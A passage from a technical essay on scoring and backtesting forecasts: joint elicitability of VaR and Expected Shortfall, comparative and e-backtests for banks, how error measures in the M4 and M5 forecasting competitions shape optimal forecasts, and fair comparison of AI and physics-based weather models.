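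The drawback is that a bank with a correct ES of 6 and a VaR of 4 would average −1 and might fail. Acerbi and Szekely find this acceptable, because a model that gets the shape of the tail wrong can get ES right only by luck. They add that the VaR backtest is also flawed, because a regulator who knew the exact long-run frequency of breaches still couldn't tell how far the forecast was from the true VaR. The ridge backtest does measure the size of an error in ES if the VaR forecast is roughly right.

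### Scoring VaR and ES together

The ridge backtest and the solution to the ranking problem both depend on VaR and ES together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the pair is jointly elicitable under mild conditions. The result surprised specialists and disproved Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a functional not elicitable by itself could belong to an elicitable pair only indirectly, as the variance does through the means of Y and Y². Acerbi and Szekely had proposed a joint scoring function in 2014, but it works only if ES stays below a fixed multiple of VaR.

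One of the scoring functions given by Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, becomes, when losses are positive,

S(v, e, L) = (1(L ≥ v) − (1 − p))(L − v) + exp(−e) × [v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − p) − e − 1].

Here 1(L ≥ v) is 1 if the loss reaches v and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary piecewise linear score for VaR. The bracket contains the expression from the ridge backtest, whose expected value is lowest at the true VaR. Since exp(−e) is always positive, both terms have their lowest expected value at the true VaR, whatever the ES forecast.

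When v is the true VaR, the part of the expected score that depends on e is exp(−e) × (ES − e − 1). Its slope is exp(−e) × (e − ES), which is negative when e is below the true ES and positive when e is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when both forecasts are right. But a bank cannot use this function to rank ES forecasts on their own, because a poor VaR forecast worsens the score of a good ES forecast.

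### Making the bank beat a standard model

A regulator can use a scoring function for the pair to compare a bank's model with a standard one, which Fissler and colleagues call a comparative backtest. A traditional backtest assumes the bank's forecasts are correct and rejects the model only if the data contradict that assumption. A comparative backtest applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the difference in average scores. The bank is in the green zone if its model is significantly better than the standard one, in the red zone if it is significantly worse, and in the yellow zone otherwise.

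If regulators approve only models in the green zone, the burden of proof moves to the bank. Fissler and colleagues compare this to the approval of new medicines, where the manufacturer must show in a trial that the drug works.

They illustrated the difference with a simulation. Each day's return is normal with variance 1 and a mean that varies randomly from day to day. An informed model uses the day's mean in its forecast, while an uninformed model issues the same forecast every day, based on the long-run distribution with variance 2. In scenario A, the bank has the informed model and the regulator's standard model is the uninformed one. Scenario B swaps them. They ran the 250-day simulation 10,000 times.

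| Backtest | A: green | A: yellow | A: red | B: green | B: yellow | B: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, 99% VaR | 89.35% | 10.65% | 0% | 89.33% | 10.67% | 0% |
| Traditional, 97.5% ES | 93.62% | 6.36% | 0.02% | 93.80% | 6.18% | 0.02% |
| Comparative, 99% VaR | 88.23% | 11.77% | 0% | 0% | 11.77% | 88.23% |
| Comparative, 97.5% VaR and ES | 87.22% | 12.78% | 0% | 0% | 12.78% | 87.22% |

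The traditional tests cannot distinguish the two scenarios. The uninformed model is right on average, so it has the correct number of breaches, and they do not cluster. But it sets capital too high on safe days and too low on dangerous ones. The comparative tests almost always put it in the red zone.

The simulation makes the comparison fairly easy because the informed model is given the source of half the variance, but about one run in eight still ends in the yellow zone. A year of data would therefore often fail to separate two models of more similar quality. A comparative test also cannot show that both models understate risk, so it seems best as an addition to traditional tests. Regulators would still have to choose one of the many joint scoring functions, a choice Fissler and colleagues leave open.

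### Should regulators have picked another measure?

Some researchers concluded that regulators should look for a measure that is elicitable by itself. Johanna Ziegel proved that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, the only coherent ones with this property are expectiles at or above the mean loss. Lower expectiles are not coherent.

Acerbi and Szekely object that expectiles can indicate diversification where there is none. A share and an option to buy it gain and lose value together, so neither protects against a fall in the other. But the expectile of the two combined is lower than the sum of their separate expectiles, whereas their combined ES equals the sum.

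Steven Kou and Xianhua Peng argued for median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond VaR. At the 97.5% level, this is the 98.75% VaR. It is therefore elicitable, and a few extreme observations hardly affect it. But it does not depend on how large the worst 1.25% of losses are, and like any VaR it can penalise diversification.

Susanne Emmer, Marie Kratz and Dirk Tasche compared VaR, ES and expectiles and found too little reason to replace ES. They suggested approximating ES by the average of four quantiles and backtesting each one as a VaR. For ES at the 97.5% level, the highest of the four is the 99.375% VaR. If the model were correct, losses would exceed this VaR fewer than twice a year on average, so backtesting it would have little power.

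Fissler and Ziegel's proof that joint forecasts of VaR and ES can be ranked weakened the case for the alternatives to ES. Banks that compute ES already have VaR, so a regulator who gives up coherence, or accepts the odd behaviour of expectiles, now gains little beyond the convenience of scoring one number instead of two.

### The Basel rules and daily monitoring

The Basel Committee's final rules of 2016 and revised standard of 2019 kept the split from its 2013 proposal. They base the capital for banks' internal models on the 97.5% ES, while the backtests count breaches of VaR. The standard binds banks only where national authorities adopt it. Canada and Japan began applying it in 2024, and in 2025 the European Commission postponed the European Union's version to January 2027.

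Most ES backtests assume a fixed sample, such as 250 days. A regulator who monitors a bank continuously, repeating such a test every day and acting on the first failure, will raise far more false alarms than the nominal 5%. Ruodu Wang, Qiuqi Wang and Johanna Ziegel developed "e-backtesting" to avoid this. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) explains how the method works and extends it.

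The method resembles a gambler who bets that the bank understates its risk. Each day's bet pays

(L − v)⁺/((1 − p)(e − v))

per unit staked. If the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is not too low, the payoff averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% VaR of 4 and an ES of 5, and the gambler stakes 1% of her money each day. On a day without a breach she loses the stake. A loss of 6 pays 2/(0.025 × 1) = 80 per unit, which multiplies her money by 1.79.

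If the bank's forecasts are sound, the probability that her money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%, however long she plays. The regulator can therefore check every day and step in as soon as the money reaches that level. Oestmann and Dickhaus note that other ES backtests often need restrictive assumptions about the model or reach their stated error rate only in large samples, and this test avoids both problems.

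The bet assumes that the VaR forecast is correct. Its payoff minus 1 is the negative of the ridge backtest value divided by e − v, so a wrong VaR forecast again counts against the bank. Wang, Wang and Ziegel also proved that no such bet can work for all loss distributions if it uses only the loss and the ES forecast.

Wang and Yu do without a VaR forecast by assuming that VaR follows a common type of time-series model. They calculate the gambler's winnings for every VaR path the model allows and use the lowest. This makes the test more cautious, but the guarantee that protects an honest bank holds only if the model allows the true VaR path.

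## How forecasting competitions choose their error measures

A forecasting competition has to turn thousands of errors into one ranking, and entrants will tune their forecasts to the measure the organisers pick. Gneiting's two remedies apply here too, so organisers can either announce the scoring function or name the functional. He adds that if they use several scoring functions that suit different functionals, entrants should be free to submit a different number for each.

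Organisers can break this rule without noticing, because a small change to a formula can change what it rewards.

### How a weight moves the target

Suppose S is consistent for a functional T, and an evaluator multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. By Gneiting's Theorem 5, the evaluator now rewards T applied to a different distribution, obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by w(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one. This is because the expected score is the sum of p(y) × w(y) × S(x, y) over the outcomes, and the sum is the same whether the weight multiplies the score or the probability.

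Absolute percentage error is absolute error weighted by 1/y, where y is the outcome. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so the optimal forecast under percentage error is the median of the reweighted distribution. If the outcomes 1, 2 and 12 are equally likely, the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/12 change their probabilities to 63%, 32% and 5%, which lowers the median from 2 to 1. Relative error, which divides by the forecast x instead of the outcome, raises the optimal forecast. It equals y × |1/x − 1/y|, where the second factor is consistent for the median, so the weights are 1, 2 and 12. The largest outcome then has 80% of the probability and becomes the median.

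| Scoring function | Weight | Target | Best forecast for 1, 2 or 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | none | median | 2 |
| Absolute percentage error | 1/y | reweighted median | 1 |
| Relative error | y | reweighted median | 12 |
| Squared error | none | mean | 5 |
| Squared percentage error | 1/y² | reweighted mean | 1.26 |
| Squared error times outcome | y | reweighted mean | 9.93 |

An evaluator who thinks that errors matter more when the outcome is large could easily make the mistake in the last row and weight errors by the outcome, which rewards forecasts of almost twice the mean. A weight fixed in advance, such as the importance of a product, is harmless because it is the same for every possible outcome.

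Gneiting recommends that businesses reconsider percentage error because it favours severe underforecasts. He thinks Chen and colleagues' proposal to add absolute percentage error to relative error deserves further study. In the example, the best forecast under that sum is about 2.5, so the biases of the two measures largely cancel.

A competition that uses both squared error and percentage error can accept two forecasts from each entrant, one for each measure. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both measures, but a statistical office like this normally publishes only one estimate per place. Gneiting therefore suggests that the office's administrative or political leadership should tell its scientists which target to aim for.

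### Scaled errors

Percentage errors and scaled errors both let an evaluator compare series measured in different units, but scaled errors do so without weighting each error by a factor that depends on the outcome. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006, divides a forecaster's mean absolute error by that of a simple reference method, such as repeating the last observed value. The divisor is the same for every entrant, so on any one series MASE ranks entrants in the same order as the mean absolute error does, and the best forecast to report is the median. If the evaluator scales squared errors in the same way, the best forecast is the mean.

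The difference matters most for products that sell only occasionally. Suppose a shop sells 5 units of an item on 30% of days and none on the rest. Mean daily sales are 1.5 units and the median is 0. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for a forecast of 1.5. A manager who chose the method with the lower MASE would therefore forecast zero sales and never restock the item. *Are you sure you’re precise* (2019), a blog post on accuracy measures, makes the same point about zero forecasts and intermittent demand.

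Consistency concerns the average score, so the theory offers little guidance on other summaries. Some evaluators use the median score, or a trimmed mean that drops the worst scores. These ignore a forecaster's occasional very large errors, which may or may not be desirable, and Gneiting sees no easy way to extend his analysis to them. The theory also can't determine how much weight to give errors in one series relative to errors in an unrelated one. Two organisers could both ask for means, score them with squared error and still choose different winners because they weight the series differently.

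### What the M competitions asked for

The best-known forecasting contests are the M competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. M4 ran from January to May 2018 and covered 100,000 time series. M5 ran from March to June 2020 and used sales data from Walmart.

| Contest | Requested | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, point forecasts | one number per period | average of sMAPE and MASE | no familiar functional |
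| M4, intervals | a 95% prediction interval | scaled interval score | 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles |
| M5 "Accuracy" | one number per product, store and day | weighted, scaled root mean squared error | approximately the mean |
| M5 "Uncertainty" | the median and four prediction intervals | weighted, scaled quantile score | nine quantiles |

According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the rules ranked point forecasts by an overall weighted average of MASE and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). sMAPE divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Despite its name, it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 10, the error is 67% for a forecast of 5 and 40% for a forecast of 15.

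The best forecast under MASE can also differ from the best under sMAPE. If 1, 2 and 12 are equally likely, the best forecast under both is 2. But if 1 and 12 each have a probability of 45% and 2 has only 10%, the best forecast under MASE is still the median, 2, while the best under sMAPE is 1 (with an expected sMAPE of 0.83, against 0.94 for 2). M4 therefore followed the advice to announce the score, but not to accept separate forecasts for measures with different targets. An entrant could in principle work out the best forecast under the combined measure, but that number would be hard to interpret.

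The interval forecasts were better matched to their error measure. *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) gives the formula, which the organisers published before the competition started. An interval's penalty is its width, plus 40 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it. This equals 40 times the sum of the piecewise linear scores for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, so the best interval runs between those two quantiles. The statistician Rob Hyndman had proposed asking for whole distributions. Makridakis, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, replied that this would have excluded more than 95% of the methods.

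*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the organisers' main report, does not cite Gneiting's 2011 article, though it does cite his 2007 article with Adrian Raftery on proper scoring rules. It also cites a 1999 article on the asymmetry of sMAPE, so the organisers knew of objections to that measure.

Kolassa (2020) stated the theory's central point in the title of an invited commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. The commentary argued that a forecaster should usually derive different point forecasts from the same predictive distribution for different measures, but M4 gave entrants no way to submit them.

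M5 came much closer to what the theory recommends. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page says that most of the competition's 42,840 series were intermittent, so a measure like MASE would have rewarded many forecasts of zero. The organisers used squared errors instead. The page also says that discussants of M4 had suggested some of the changes, so the organisers may have learned of the theory from critics like Kolassa rather than from Gneiting's 2011 article.

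The mean is close to the optimal forecast under the M5 measure, but not exactly optimal, because the measure takes a square root for each series before averaging across series. For a single day, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, and the median minimizes its expected value. M5 averaged the squared errors over many days before taking the root, which brings the optimal forecast closer to the mean.

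Squared error also suited the structure of M5. Entrants submitted 30,490 point forecasts for individual products in individual stores, and the organisers added these up to judge forecasts for departments, stores and states. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means, which isn't always true of medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) illustrates this with two products whose sales follow the same gamma distribution, with density y·e^(−y) and mean 2. The forecast that minimises expected absolute percentage error for each product is the median of the density divided by y, or e^(−y), which is 0.693.

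| Error measure | Best forecast per product | Sum of the two | Best for total, independent sales | Best for total, positive correlation | Best for total, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Absolute percentage | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Under percentage error, the best forecast for the total of two independent products is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for each. If a company grades its forecasts by percentage error and also requires them to add up, they can't all be the best forecasts by that measure.

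In the "Uncertainty" track, the scoring functions matched the quantities that entrants were asked to forecast. Entrants gave the median and both ends of four prediction intervals, nine quantiles in all. The organisers scored each with the piecewise linear function for that quantile, scaled and weighted by series. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as forecasting the whole distribution of sales, and the nine quantiles are a practical approximation to that distribution.

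### Does a mismatch change the ranking?

Some forecasting researchers doubt that the choice of error measure matters much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that a forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the loss function used to fit a model to the one used to judge it. It adds that there is little evidence that matching would affect which methods do best. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which average rankings differed only slightly between the common measures.

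These results are compatible with the theory, under which a mismatch can reverse a ranking but doesn't always do so. If distributions are roughly symmetric, the choice between squared and absolute error hardly matters. If all the methods forecast the same functional, a measure that targets a different one may worsen their scores about equally. Neither condition is safe to assume for a contest with prizes and intermittent sales data, where an entrant can gain by forecasting zero.

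At least one M4 team tuned its forecasts to the competition's error measure. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that Darin and Stellwagen came first on the weekly series using commercial software and a performance indicator that matched the measure. The two forecasters also reviewed and revised doubtful forecasts, so it is unclear how much the matching contributed.

### Weather scores and missing outcomes

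Meteorologists often want a score to be "equitable", meaning that all constant forecasts have the same expected score in the local climate, so nobody can do well by always forecasting a dry day. The rainfall score SEEPS has this property, and Taggart and Loveday show how it leads to the odd forecasts described earlier.

A score that depends only on whether rainfall exceeds 5 mm might give a penalty of α for a miss and 1 − α for a false alarm. It is equitable only if α is the proportion of days on which local rainfall is 5 mm or less. If that proportion is 95%, the penalty for a miss is 19 times that for a false alarm, and the best forecast is above 5 mm whenever the chance of such rain exceeds 5%. At a wet place where the proportion is 40%, the chance must exceed 60%. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance at both places should forecast more than 5 mm only at the dry one. An equitable score may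 suit a user who cares about locally unusual weather, but it is a poor way to find the model with the best estimate of mean or median rainfall.

Sometimes the available data rule out a functional. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology consider a system that forecasts when a river will flood, up to 168 hours ahead. If there is no flood by then, the evaluator records only that the time to flooding exceeds 168 hours. They prove that the mean is not elicitable under such a cut-off, but quantiles still are, using an adjusted version of their usual score.

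Suppose two distributions are identical up to 168 hours and both give a 10% chance of a later flood, which one puts at 200 hours and the other at 2,000. Their means differ by 180 hours, but they imply the same records, so no score computed from the records can favour the correct mean in both cases. Their medians are the same, so the organiser of such a contest should ask for a median or another quantile, and say which. In the researchers' simulation of failure times, the best-informed forecaster's distribution for one product had a mean of 4.79 months, a median of 4.48 and a 10% quantile of 3.90.

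### When announcing the score is unfair

Comparisons of weather models have exposed a problem with Gneiting's advice to announce the score in advance. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, and evaluators then compare them with physics-based models by root mean squared error. A physics-based model simulates the atmosphere and has no loss function to adjust, so announcing the score helps only the AI models. Weather services also correct the output of physics-based models statistically before publishing it, but many comparisons use the raw output.

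*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes converting each model's output into probabilities before scoring it. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that adds up the squared differences between the forecast's cumulative distribution and that of a perfect forecast. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

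The "potential CRPS" (PC) method assigns a distribution to each of a model's outputs for the evaluation period. It uses the outcomes to choose the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS over that period, on the condition that a higher output never has a lower quantile at any level. That lowest average is the model's PC. Only the order of the outputs affects it, so reporting a mean instead of a median does not improve the score.

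They checked this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and four forecasters who all know the same "weather state" but report different functions of it.

| What the forecaster reports | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Score for 90% quantile | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
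| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each conventional score picks the forecaster who reports its own target, while PC treats the four as equals.

They applied PC to forecasts for 2020 from HRES, the European Centre's leading physics-based model, and two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast beat the other two for air pressure, temperature and wind speed at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but lost to it for temperature. So GraphCast's lead did not come only from being trained on the score used to evaluate it.

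PC measures how good a forecast could become after correction, so it is the wrong measure for anyone who uses the raw numbers. A model that output 1, 2 and 3 on days when the outcomes were 5, 7 and 20 would get a perfect score of zero, because the order is right. PC also fits the correction to the same data that it scores, and ignores whether forecasts for different places and variables are physically consistent with one another. Gneiting and colleagues still think it is better in principle to announce a loss function or a functional, and offer PC for cases where doing so would give some competitors an advantage.

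*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the approach with a version of CRPS that gives more weight to chosen ranges of outcomes. It applies the weight to regions of the forecast distribution instead of multiplying the whole score by a function of the outcome, so it avoids the shift in target that Theorem 5 describes.

The unfairness largely disappears when both kinds of model issue probabilities, because under every strictly proper scoring rule forecasters expect their best score when they report the distribution they believe. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes such a comparison using GenCast and FGN, newer AI models that issue probabilistic forecasts, as physics-based ensembles do. It notes that a conventional AI model estimates a mean, whereas HRES produces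 one physically possible course of the weather, so a single error measure compares two different kinds of forecast.
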